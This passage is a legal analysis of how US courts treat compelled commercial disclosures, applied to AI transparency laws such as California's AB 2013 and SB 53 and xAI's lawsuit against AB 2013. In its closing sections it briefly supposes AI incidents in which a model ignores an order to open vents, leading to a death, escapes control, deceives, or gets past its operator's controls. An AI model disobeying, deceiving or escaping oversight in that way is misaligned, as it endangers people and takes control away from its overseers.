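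Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures that governments required of businesses. That began to change with the Supreme Court's decision in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). The case was about crisis pregnancy centers, which offer pregnancy-related services and try to dissuade women from having abortions. California required licensed centers to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost contraception, prenatal care and abortion, and to give them a phone number to call. Unlicensed centers had to state on site and in all their advertising that they had no medical license.

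The Court found, by five votes to four, that both notices probably violated the First Amendment. It declined to apply Zauderer to the licensed centers' notice because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because it mentioned abortion, which the Court called "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The notice would have failed even an intermediate test, because California had exempted most of the clinics that served low-income women and could have advertised its programs itself.

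The notice for unlicensed centers failed even if Zauderer applied. The state had to prove that the notice solved a real problem, and it offered no evidence that women mistook these centers for licensed clinics. The notice was also too burdensome. A billboard that said only "Choose Life" would also have needed a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

Stenz (2019), in *The Demise of Zauderer*, argues that *NIFLA* changed what "uncontroversial" means. Other courts had asked only whether the required statement was accurate. After *NIFLA*, even an indisputable fact could fail to qualify for the easier test because of its subject. The Court did say it wasn't questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible" or uncontroversial facts about commercial products. This protects familiar labels but is less helpful for a new kind of disclosure, and it doesn't explain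 how a judge should recognize a controversy.

The Ninth Circuit at first read *NIFLA* narrowly. In 2019 it upheld, under *Zauderer*, a Berkeley law that required phone retailers to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allowed. Scientists disagreed about whether phone radiation was dangerous, but the court said the warning didn't force retailers to "take sides in a heated political controversy" (quoted in Sokhansanj and Arnold).

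Later decisions treated scientific disagreement as a controversy too. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that the state lists as causes of cancer. The list includes acrylamide, which forms in starchy foods during frying or roasting, and the weedkiller glyphosate. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, but the US Environmental Protection Agency considered it unlikely to cause cancer. The Ninth Circuit ruled against compulsory warnings about acrylamide in 2022 and glyphosate in 2023 because reputable scientists disputed the risk.

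These cases are hard to reconcile with the one about phones. Part of the difference may be that Berkeley's warning accurately reported a federal guideline, while the cancer warnings presented California's own disputed conclusion as fact. But the court also rejected a glyphosate warning, proposed by California, that described the disagreement between the agencies, because readers would still come away thinking that glyphosate was dangerous. A state that requires a warning about a disputed risk may therefore fail the easier test even if every word of the warning is true.

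### Reports on content moderation

In 2024 the Ninth Circuit decided two cases about laws that required companies to write reports rather than display warnings. The same three judges heard both cases on the same day in July, and one of them wrote both opinions.

The Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned AB 587, a California law that required social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue to report to the state attorney general every six months. Companies had to state whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment, foreign political interference and, after an amendment, the distribution of controlled substances. They also had to describe their policies on each category and report how many posts they had flagged. A company that omitted or misrepresented required information could face a penalty of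 up to $15,000 per violation per day.

The trial judge thought that the reports didn't fit the usual definition of commercial speech very well, but applied Zauderer anyway and found that AB 587 would probably survive. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to the parts about these categories and ordered an injunction against them. California hadn't argued that they could pass that test, so the result depended almost entirely on which test the court chose.

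The appeals court's main reason was that the reports would reveal opinions. A platform's existing terms of service may well be commercial speech, but its views on what counts as hate speech or misinformation are not. California argued that it was asking only for transparency, and that a company with no policy on a subject could say so. The court answered that the important question was "transparency into what?" If every disclosure that might interest customers were commercial speech, a state could make a company publish its managers' political affiliations.

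The court also thought that California could have required less. For example, a company might disclose whether it moderated a category of speech without having to define the category, or publish a sample of the posts it had removed without having to explain why. The court did not say that either alternative would be constitutional.

The court did not rule on AB 587's requirement that platforms post their terms of service, which X hadn't appealed, or on the requirement that they describe how they enforce those terms. It also distinguished AB 587 from laws in Texas and Florida, which required platforms to disclose their moderation standards or general statistics without naming any controversial category. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits had applied Zauderer to those laws, but the Supreme Court set aside both decisions in 2024 for other reasons.

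Goldman (2023), in *Zauderer & Compelled Editorial Transparency*, had already argued that the explanations publishers are forced to give for their editorial decisions are neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, and usually have nothing to do with the terms of an offer. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning is similar but narrower, because it depends on the categories California chose.

### Reports on risks to children

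In *NetChoice*, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta challenged the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022. The Act required companies to write a report before offering a new online service that children were likely to use, assessing whether the service could harm them. The report had to address eight factors, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". The company also had to make a plan with a timetable for reducing any risks it identified, and give its reports to the attorney general on request.

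The court found this requirement probably unconstitutional under strict scrutiny. A company can't estimate the risk that children will see harmful material without first deciding what is harmful. The judges considered the state's own example of a student who researches eating disorders for a school project and is then shown more material on the subject. Some of that material might be dangerous and some might help, so the company would have to give an opinion on which was which. It would then have to protect children from whatever it had judged harmful, which the court said turned companies into censors for the state.

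The judges thought that California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging companies to offer voluntary content filters, teaching parents to use them, and enforcing existing criminal laws. Confidentiality helped the state's case only slightly, because it made the reports less of a burden but also meant that they did little to inform the public.

The ruling does not bar all compelled disclosure. California's privacy rules require large data companies to disclose how many people have asked them to delete or correct personal information. The judges called that disclosure "purely factual" and very different from a report on harm to children. They also wrote that requiring businesses to measure certain risks from their services and report them to the government "might not create a problem". They objected in this case because the risk to be reported was that children would see speech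 the state disliked.

Both laws were vulnerable to a facial challenge, which attacks a whole provision instead of its use against one company. The Supreme Court made such challenges harder to win in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which requires a law's unconstitutional applications to substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The challenges to the two California laws met that standard because every company that wrote a report had to address the same contentious subjects. The Ninth Circuit declined to reach the same conclusion about the rest of the children's act, because much of it might not restrict speech in most cases. In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* upheld part of a further injunction and lifted the rest.

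### How far Zauderer reaches

Even when a disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, judges disagree about whether the easier test applies for any substantial government purpose or only for preventing deception. The wording of Zauderer (1985) supports the narrow reading, since it refers to the state's interest in "preventing deception of consumers". The Supreme Court has never upheld a disclosure requirement under Zauderer for any other reason. Morgan (2025), in a paper for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, complains that the government now gets "a cut of commercial advertising for its own priorities".

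The decision's reasoning better supports the broad reading. If a company has little interest in hiding a fact from its customers, that interest is just as small whether the government wants to prevent fraud, reduce pollution or help people eat better. *NIFLA* also fits this reading, since the Court said, without mentioning deception, that it wasn't questioning factual disclosures about commercial products. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the narrow reading as a minority position, but it has some influence. In March 2026, the judge in xAI's challenge to California's training-data law chose *Central Hudson* partly because the Supreme Court had so rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising.

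The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many challenges to federal agencies, has read Zauderer both broadly and narrowly. In *American Meat Institute v. US Department of Agriculture* (2014), meat companies objected to labels that named the countries where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The full court upheld the labels under Zauderer, although nobody claimed that unlabeled meat deceived shoppers, and overruled its earlier decisions to the extent that they had limited the test to deception. It pointed to the long history of country-of-origin labels, shoppers' interest in them and their possible use during an outbreak of food poisoning.

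A year later, in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a panel of the same court voted two to one to strike down a different required statement about where products came from. Congress had told companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products, such as tin and gold, had financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A company that couldn't rule this out had to state, in a report to the securities regulator and on its own website, that its products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The ruling left in place the duty to investigate and file a report.

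The majority reasoned first that Zauderer applies only to advertising and point-of-sale labels, and second that the phrase wasn't purely factual because it implied moral responsibility for a war. The second reason seems more convincing. Shoppers can draw their own conclusions from a country's name on a meat label, whereas "conflict free" already contains a judgment. The first reason would have much wider effects, because it would rule out Zauderer's easier test for almost anything a company writes in a report to an agency. The Fifth Circuit didn't follow it in 2023, when it applied Zauderer to a rule that required companies to tell investors why they were buying back their own shares.

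### The courts that would hear New York and Illinois cases

The Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. Appeals from New York go to the Second Circuit, which has been more willing to uphold laws that require factual disclosures. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), it upheld a Vermont law that required labels on light bulbs containing mercury, even though the law aimed to reduce pollution. In 2009 it upheld New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts on their menus. In both cases it applied the lenient test without requiring the government to show deception.

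The Second Circuit still expects a state to have a good reason for requiring a disclosure. In 1996 it blocked a Vermont law that required labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, because the state had relied on little more than consumers' curiosity. Courts in New York may also block laws that require companies to disclose opinions. In 2023 a federal trial judge there blocked a state law that made social media companies publish a policy on hateful conduct, and the state appealed. Goldman (2024) points out in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* that the *X Corp.* decision doesn't cite the New York ruling, although the two laws raised similar issues.

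Appeals from Illinois go to the Seventh Circuit, which has distinguished sharply between fact and opinion. An Illinois law required retailers to put a large "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games. In *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), the court struck down the requirement under strict scrutiny because it depended on a subjective judgment about each game. The court contrasted the sticker with Vermont's mercury labels, since anyone can test whether a bulb contains mercury.

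The Seventh Circuit also defines commercial speech fairly broadly, which could help a state defend a disclosure law. In *Jordan v. Jewel Food Stores* (2014), a supermarket chain received a free page in a commemorative magazine in return for stocking the issue, and used the page to congratulate the basketball player Michael Jordan. The page didn't offer anything for sale, but it carried the chain's logo and slogan, and the court classified it as commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit quoted that case in *X Corp.* and still decided that AB 587's reports weren't commercial. The Seventh Circuit might reach the same conclusion, because a report to the government promotes a brand much less than a magazine page does.

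The Supreme Court could remove these differences. In June 2026 Sokhansanj and Arnold still described the doctrine as "in flux", unsettled most by the Court's decision in *NIFLA*. The Court showed some flexibility about the tests in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), on a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. The law singled out speech by its content, which would normally mean strict scrutiny, but the Court considered the burden on adults incidental, so it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the age checks. This may encourage states to argue that their disclosure laws also affect speech only incidentally, although an age check, unlike a disclosure law, doesn't require a website to express anything.

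The Texas law also required the websites to display warnings that pornography damages mental health. The Fifth Circuit blocked those warnings because it considered them too contentious to qualify for review under Zauderer, and the Supreme Court did not review that part of the decision. California and other states now require similar warnings on social media. In *The Right Not to Speak* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), Calvert argues that these warnings are subjective and probably unconstitutional. A challenge to them would give the courts another chance to decide how much scientific disagreement makes a warning controversial.

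## xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The closest thing so far to a direct test of an AI transparency mandate is a lawsuit over AB 2013, a 2024 California law that makes developers publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It asked for a preliminary injunction, lost in March 2026, and argued its appeal before the Ninth Circuit on November 18. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

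### What developers must publish

AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system released since January 1, 2022 and offers it to Californians, even for free. Unlike SB 53, it has no revenue or computing threshold, so it covers small companies as well as frontier developers.

The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its own website. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, a legal blog post that reproduces much of the court's ruling, lists the twelve topics the summary must cover:

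- Origins: the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when the data were collected, and when the developer first used them.
- Contents: the number of data points (a range will do), the types of data, and whether the datasets include copyrighted or other protected material, personal information, or combined information about consumers.
- Use: how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them, and whether it used synthetic data, which it generated instead of collecting.

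The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft, and defense systems available only to federal bodies.

It is unclear how detailed a summary AB 2013 requires. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on one of her drawings. She might learn a dataset's name and the years of collection, but the law doesn't expressly require a list of individual works. AB 2013 also contains no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's general unfair competition law. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor tried to enforce the law as of January 2026.

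OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing. OpenAI's summary names only broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, and information from users. xAI also posted a short summary "as a precaution", but argued that California might find it inadequate. The lawsuit is therefore mostly about how much more the state could demand. If summaries this general satisfy the law, xAI has lost very little by complying.

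### What xAI argues

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) also raises trade-secret and vagueness claims, which a later section covers. On speech, xAI's basic objection is that AB 2013 forces developers to publish facts they would rather withhold. xAI compares it to the laws that failed in *NIFLA*, *Riley* and *X Corp.*, and concludes that strict scrutiny applies.

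xAI also accuses California of discriminating by viewpoint, for two reasons. The first is the exemptions: a developer of aircraft software may keep its training data secret, while a developer of a creative-writing model may not. Sokhansanj considers this weak, and it is hard to see what opinion the state favors by exempting aircraft software. The second reason is more serious. A legislative analysis of the bill said that disclosure would help to "identify and mitigate biases" in AI systems. In xAI's view, California wants to influence what models say by exposing what goes into them, and developers may drop datasets that they fear the state will consider biased.

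xAI argues that the law fails even under intermediate scrutiny because the summaries don't help consumers. It says people choose a chatbot by how well it works, and they can judge that better from test results than from a list of datasets. But rivals could use the list to find data they lack. xAI also objects that the law covers old models that hardly anyone still uses.

xAI set out its view of the more lenient tests most fully in a different case. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit had upheld an Oregon law that makes drug manufacturers report how they set their prices, and the industry asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) urges the Court to limit commercial speech to statements that do no more than propose a transaction. Under this view, Zauderer lets a state correct a misleading advertisement, but not make a silent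 company speak. (xAI concedes that health and safety warnings may also qualify, because they have a long history.) Otherwise, it warns, a state could make Hermès explain the price of a handbag, or make Goldman Sachs publish its junior bankers' working hours.

The worry about limits is reasonable, but xAI's solution would exclude much ordinary regulation from the lenient test. Sokhansanj points out that the same logic could restrict financial, environmental, and health and safety disclosures.

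### Why the judge refused an injunction

Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court for the Central District of California denied xAI's request on March 4, 2026. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that he first had to decide whether the disclosures were commercial speech, because strict scrutiny would apply if they were not.

The judge found that the disclosures required by AB 2013 were probably commercial speech. A training-data summary doesn't offer anything for sale, but the Ninth Circuit has treated some disclosures as commercial because they inform people about an actual or potential transaction. The judge reasoned that these summaries do the same for people choosing between AI models. For example, someone who wants medical answers might reasonably ask whether a model was trained on medical data, and there is "nothing political" about that question.

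This reasoning also answered much of the viewpoint claim. The judge accepted that some customers might use the summaries to avoid models they consider politically biased, but said they were entitled to do so. She found nothing in the statute to suggest a plan to censor models because of their data. The judge also noted that a phrase xAI had quoted, about data "riddled with" biases, came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator. That reply is incomplete because xAI had also quoted the passage about mitigating biases. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports the law, quotes that passage from the same legislative analysis as evidence of the state's aims.

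Having found that the speech was commercial, the judge had to choose between the Zauderer and Central Hudson tests. The judge "might be inclined" to find the disclosures factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would meet all of Zauderer's requirements, but chose Central Hudson because the Supreme Court had so rarely applied Zauderer outside misleading advertising. The judge wrote that xAI had asked for Zauderer, but xAI's motion never cites the case.

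The choice of test is the most questionable part of the ruling. In the 2019 case about Berkeley's phone warnings, the Ninth Circuit held that Zauderer isn't limited to preventing deception, and a trial judge in California has to follow the Ninth Circuit. But the Ninth Circuit used Central Hudson for Oregon's drug-price law, so the judge had a recent example of that approach.

Under Central Hudson, the judge said it "strains credulity" to claim that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But it remained unclear whether high-level summaries help consumers make important decisions, and whether AB 2013 demands more than it needs to. Consumers' curiosity alone generally doesn't justify compelling speech, and California hadn't yet had to prove that it had a better reason.

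xAI had therefore shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not the likelihood that an injunction requires. Part of the problem was its evidence. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. A company that described a particular dataset and the harm from naming its source might do better, though it would have to find a way to tell the court without telling its rivals.

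### The appeal

xAI told the Ninth Circuit in May that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In the appeal, No. 26-1591, it argues again that AB 2013's disclosures aren't commercial because they don't propose a transaction, and adds that it has no economic motive to make them. It distinguishes the Oregon case because drug manufacturers there report to an agency, whereas AB 2013 makes developers address the public themselves. It also objects to the two topics that ask about purpose: how the data further the system's purpose, and why the developer cleaned them. In a September reply, it said that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

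In a July brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California responds that facts that help people choose between AI models are "classic commercial speech". The state wants a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. It says the summaries would help people compare systems and work out where a model's biases or limitations come from. It also says xAI hasn't identified any specific trade secret it would have to reveal.

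Two outside briefs support the state. One is from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends speakers against the government. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* summarizes its argument that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that promote the flow of accurate information about commercial products. The institute asks the court to uphold the ruling on the First Amendment claim but takes no position on the other claims, according to its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*.

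Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed the second brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups. They compare the summaries to ingredient labels and note that xAI's lawyers made the same comparison in court when discussing trade secrets. On economic motive, they reply convincingly that food companies don't want to disclose saturated fat either, and that a disclosure law would be pointless if it covered only what companies were eager to disclose.

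The coalition also answers the objection about bias better than the judge did. In data science, "bias" often means only that the data are unrepresentative. A traffic model trained on weekday commutes will make poor predictions for weekends, and a diagnostic model trained only on older patients may miss disease in younger ones. Disclosing this kind of bias doesn't require a political opinion. But a chatbot's training data can also be politically unbalanced, so the technical meaning doesn't fully resolve xAI's concern.

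The brief gives several reasons why the information matters. Researchers have found child sexual abuse material in prominent training datasets, and parents may want to avoid models trained on them. Businesses may be liable if a model they use infringes copyright or reveals personal data. These interests are stronger than curiosity, but a summary that lists only "public internet data" would do little to serve them. Accepting more general summaries would therefore weaken xAI's claim of harm, but also California's claim that the summaries help anyone.

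At the November argument, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Reuters, as relayed by Popular AI. This is probably the hardest question for the state. One useful answer is that the disclosure must be factual, concern a product people can buy or use, and not be unduly burdensome. Those limits would exclude a report on which opinions a company considers hateful, but they would still let the state ask many questions about how companies make their products. A judge's question at argument is weak evidence of how the court will rule.

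### What a ruling would mean for other AI laws

The Ninth Circuit is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief. xAI's speech claim challenges the law as it applies to xAI, so an injunction based on that claim might not protect other developers. But other companies could rely on the court's reasoning, which might be broad or narrow whichever side wins.

| Ruling | Possible reasoning | Effect on other AI laws |
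|---|---|---|
| Broad, for xAI | Only proposals to trade are commercial speech, so strict scrutiny applies. | Most duties to publish information would be hard to defend, including those in SB 53. |
| Narrow, for xAI | AB 2013 asks for more than consumers need, or its questions about purpose go too far. | Legislatures could still require disclosures but would have to ask for less, or prove that the information is useful. |
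| Narrow, for California | xAI hasn't shown on this evidence that it will probably win. | Little would change, and xAI could still win later. |
| Broad, for California | Zauderer covers factual disclosures about AI products. | Factual disclosures would be fairly safe. Duties to publish opinions would remain open to challenge. |

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. That risk is real, but a Ninth Circuit decision wouldn't bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois. A three-judge panel normally has to follow the circuit's earlier decisions, so xAI's broadest argument would be easier to win in the Supreme Court. Two supporters of California's position told Transformer they expected the state to win. A ruling for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would probably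 threaten other AI laws less.

Transformer also reports a concern that Central Hudson alone would give companies a stronger basis for suing and delaying new laws. Laws can survive the test, as the Oregon ruling and the November decision on greenhouse gas reports showed. But the test requires a state to explain why it needs each piece of information, so legislatures would benefit from gathering evidence of that need before they pass a law.

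### A law aimed at a model's outputs

xAI has also challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudification", which means using AI to make realistic nude images from ordinary photographs. That law is aimed at what a model produces, not at what its developer discloses. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation and that xAI sued in July 2026, calling the ban an overbroad restriction on speech. The trial judge refused an injunction, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed. An appeals court then temporarily blocked the law, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported on October 2.

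That success has little bearing on AB 2013. Minnesota's law limits what a model may produce, so a court may have to decide whether the images are protected speech and whether the ban is too broad. AB 2013 requires xAI to describe a product and doesn't restrict Grok's output. A state can invoke Zauderer to defend a compelled disclosure, but not a ban on images.

xAI's argument about bias tries to connect the two kinds of law, by treating a disclosure duty as an indirect way to control outputs. It would be much stronger if xAI could show that a developer had actually removed data because it had to disclose them.

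## Whether incident reports and safety assessments would survive a free-speech challenge

The closest guide to how courts would treat AI incident reports and safety assessments is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, in which business groups challenged two California climate disclosure laws. The Ninth Circuit decided the case on November 9, 2026, nine days before xAI argued its appeal. The court let California require companies to report their own emissions, but found that the state probably can't make them report other companies' emissions or assess how climate change threatens their finances. An AI incident report is more like a company's report of its own emissions, while a forecast of catastrophic risk is more like the other two disclosures.

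### The climate disclosure ruling

California passed both laws in 2023. SB 253 covers companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, and SB 261 covers those with more than $500 million. SB 253 applies to about 1,971 companies and SB 261 to about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

| Duty | What a company must report | Test the court applied | Result |
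|---|---|---|---|
| SB 253, Scopes 1 and 2 | Emissions from its own sources and from the energy it buys | Intermediate | Probably constitutional |
| SB 253, Scope 3 | Emissions by suppliers, customers and others it doesn't control | Strict | Probably unconstitutional |
| SB 261 | Its climate-related financial risks and what it is doing about them | Strict | Probably unconstitutional |

The court classified reports of a company's own emissions as commercial speech because they contain facts about its operations that matter to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court comparing these disclosures to "product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may indicate lower returns. No company had to accept blame for its emissions or endorse the state's climate policy.

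That finding weakens one of xAI's arguments. At the hearing in January, the US Chamber of Commerce argued for a narrow view of commercial speech, in which compelled disclosures usually appear in advertisements, on labels or at the point of sale. JD Supra's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* reports that the Chamber contrasted these with a report posted on a company's website. But the court treated the emissions reports as commercial speech, although they don't offer anything for sale.

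Under intermediate scrutiny, California had to show that the reports directly advanced a substantial interest. The court accepted two interests, informing investors and reducing emissions, and credited studies finding that similar mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. Morrison Foerster expl​ains that the court rejected a third interest, preventing misleading environmental claims, because California hadn't shown that companies that discuss climate change routinely mislead people.

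Scope 3 emissions were different because they come from other people's conduct. A company would have to collect figures from its suppliers and customers or estimate them from industry averages, and the court thought neither method accurate enough to justify the burden. California also had no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

SB 261 required companies to predict matters such as future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and to judge how climate change should influence their strategy. All three judges agreed that the law probably failed. They called the required judgments "value-laden" and the subject "politically fraught", according to Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*.

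The ruling has several limits as a precedent. It decides only whether California may enforce the laws while the case continues, and it doesn't bind the federal courts that would hear challenges to the New York and Illinois AI laws. The judges were also divided, with Judge Mark Bennett favoring blocking both climate laws completely. WilmerHale put the usual deadline for requesting a rehearing at around November 23, and the Supreme Court could also take the case. Both climate laws require public reports, so the judges had no reason to decide how much information a state may require to be reported confidentially.

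Applying the ruling to AI therefore requires inference. Transformer's July article on the legal threat to SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 mentioned no lawsuit against those laws themselves.

### Confidential incident reports

A report on the factory death described earlier, in which a model did not carry out an order to open the vents, would mostly record past events involving the developer's own model. The developer has the logs, so it doesn't have to estimate anything from industry averages.

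A company's lawyers would concentrate on the part of California's form where the company must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Reporting that a model escaped control is partly a judgment, and reporting that its deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" is also a prediction, which makes the form more like SB 261. The lawyers could also compare the form to Scope 3 reporting, because if thieves steal a model's weights and use them to injure someone, the report is largely about what the thieves did.

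The state has good answers to most of these objections. A developer reports only incidents that it discovers, whereas Scope 3 required a company to estimate emissions from everyone it did business with. A death or an ignored order is also much easier to establish than how climate change will affect future profits. The deception category is harder to defend, because two careful engineers could examine the same logs and disagree about whether catastrophe had become more likely.

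A requirement to report near misses could survive or fail a free-speech challenge, depending on how the law defines them. A developer that must report when an agent gets past its operator's controls is reporting something that happened. But if it must report any event that could have led to mass casualties, it has to imagine what might have happened next and report its opinion. The control-based definition in the federal agencies' voluntary guidance would therefore be more likely to survive.

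### Whether a confidential report is compelled speech at all

A state could argue, more ambitiously, that the First Amendment hardly restricts requirements to file reports that only an agency will read. The best authority for this argument is *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, an opinion by Brown (2011) for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

Full Value was a hedge fund that bought stakes in companies to influence how they were run. Federal law requires investment managers with at least $100 million in securities to report their holdings every quarter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which normally publishes them. The fund feared publication would drive up the price of shares it still wanted to buy. It asked the SEC for confidential treatment and an exemption, but refused to supply the information the SEC needed to consider the requests.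 It then claimed the law compelled it to speak.

The court declined to rule on publication of the fund's holdings, because the SEC might still agree to keep them secret. But it ruled against the fund on disclosure to the SEC, reasoning that the agency would be the fund's "only audience" and that the law was not a disguised attempt to manipulate public debate. It compared the duty to filing a tax return and required only that the duty be a rational way of achieving the government's goal. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Stride, 2011, *Fund's Disclosure Fight Falls Short In Supreme Court*), but that doesn't mean it approved of the reasoning.

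Much of this reasoning applies to SB 53 incident reports. They go to a state office, and California exempts them from public-records requests. If a developer sued over the risk that the state might later publish a report, a court could find the claim premature, as happened with the fund's claim.

But the decision is narrower than it appears. The fund had asked the SEC for special treatment, and the SEC needed the information to decide whether to grant it. An AI developer with an incident to report hasn't asked the state for anything. The court also stressed that First Amendment principles apply differently to securities regulation, and a judge might not extend that reasoning to AI.

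The Ninth Circuit was less accepting of reports to the state in *NetChoice*, where it found that California's required reports on risks to children were compelled speech even though the attorney general would keep them confidential. The two decisions are consistent if the content of a report matters more than its audience. The fund had to list its shares, while the online services had to say which content might harm children. On that reading, an agency can require a confidential factual account of an accident, but promising to keep opinions confidential doesn't exempt a demand for them from First Amendment scrutiny.

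A third case involves an Oregon law that covers drugs costing at least $100 a month whose price has risen by at least 10% in a year. Manufacturers must report prices, costs, revenue, profits and the factors behind the increase. Oregon argued in its *Appellants Opening Brief* (2024) that the state needs only a rational basis to require routine factual reports to the government, whether or not they are commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit upheld the law, but it found that the reports were commercial speech, because they contain economic information about particular products on the market, and that the law passed intermediate scrutiny.

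In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), Judges Koh and Bea disagreed about whether a law could require drug companies to explain price increases. Koh wrote the opinion upholding the law. Bea thought that making a company explain its pricing strategy compelled noncommercial speech and failed strict scrutiny, but he accepted the duties to report a drug's price, its revenue and how long it had been on sale. This suggests a fairly skeptical judge might accept the factual parts of an AI incident report and object only to requiring the developer's reasons.

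Commentators and litigants have read the Oregon decision broadly. *What you don't know can hurt you* (partoftheappeal) concludes that reporting requirements in the Ninth Circuit face strict scrutiny only if they compel a political or ideological statement. In its request for Supreme Court review, PhRMA (2026), the drug industry's trade association, similarly describes the decision as applying intermediate scrutiny to all reporting requirements for "product-specific" information. The first reading is hard to reconcile with *Sanchez*, where the court applied strict scrutiny even though the tonnage of carbon dioxide from a supplier's trucks isn't an ideological statement.

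The Oregon decision also leaves open how courts would treat confidential AI incident reports. Oregon posts most of what it receives online, where buyers can use it. In *Sanchez* too, the court relied on the usefulness of emissions figures to investors. No customer or investor will read a confidential incident report, so a state may struggle to connect it to any transaction. Confidentiality helps the state argue that the First Amendment barely applies, but makes strict scrutiny more likely if that argument fails.

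A requirement to report incidents might survive even strict scrutiny, because few events trigger it, the form is short, and a state clearly needs to know when an AI system has killed someone. It is probably easier to defend than any duty to assess risk, although a Ninth Circuit panel that followed *NetChoice* closely could still make the state's defense difficult.

### Published model reports

The transparency report that SB 53 requires with each new model looks fairly safe from a free-speech challenge, at least the part that lists the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. These are facts about a product that help people decide whether to use it. The Oregon decision supports the state because the law in that case was also about particular products on the market.

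xAI's narrow definition of commercial speech would exclude such a report, but recent decisions make that definition hard to defend in the Ninth Circuit. A company might also object that "intended uses" forces it to take a position on how people should use a model. This seems weak, since the developer chooses the uses and nearly every product manual describes them.

Large developers must also include a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments in the same report. A court could strike down that requirement and leave the rest, much as the *Sanchez* panel treated the two halves of SB 253 differently.

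### Published safety frameworks

A safety framework is worryingly similar to an SB 261 report. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit's January 9 2026 hearing on SB 261* contrasts that law with one that only requires a company to report a number. SB 261 required companies to describe a risk and the measures they had adopted to reduce it, under headings such as governance and strategy. A frontier developer must likewise describe how it assesses and limits a risk, and experts disagree about the subject.

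The state's best argument is that a framework describes what a company does, not what it believes. An investigator can check a factual statement such as "We test every model for its ability to help make a biological weapon, and a committee must approve the release." Sokhansanj and Arnold note that even when the Ninth Circuit blocked mandatory reports on content moderation in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it suggested that a law could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies.

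SB 53 also lets developers choose their own methods, so a company doesn't have to adopt the state's opinion about how best to prevent a disaster. But a company that thinks catastrophic risk is exaggerated must still publish a document about managing it. California lost in *X Corp.* after making a similar argument, that a platform with no policy on a subject could say so. The stronger distinction is that SB 53 defines a catastrophe by deaths, injuries and property damage, so a developer doesn't have to decide for itself what counts as one, as a social media company does with extremism.

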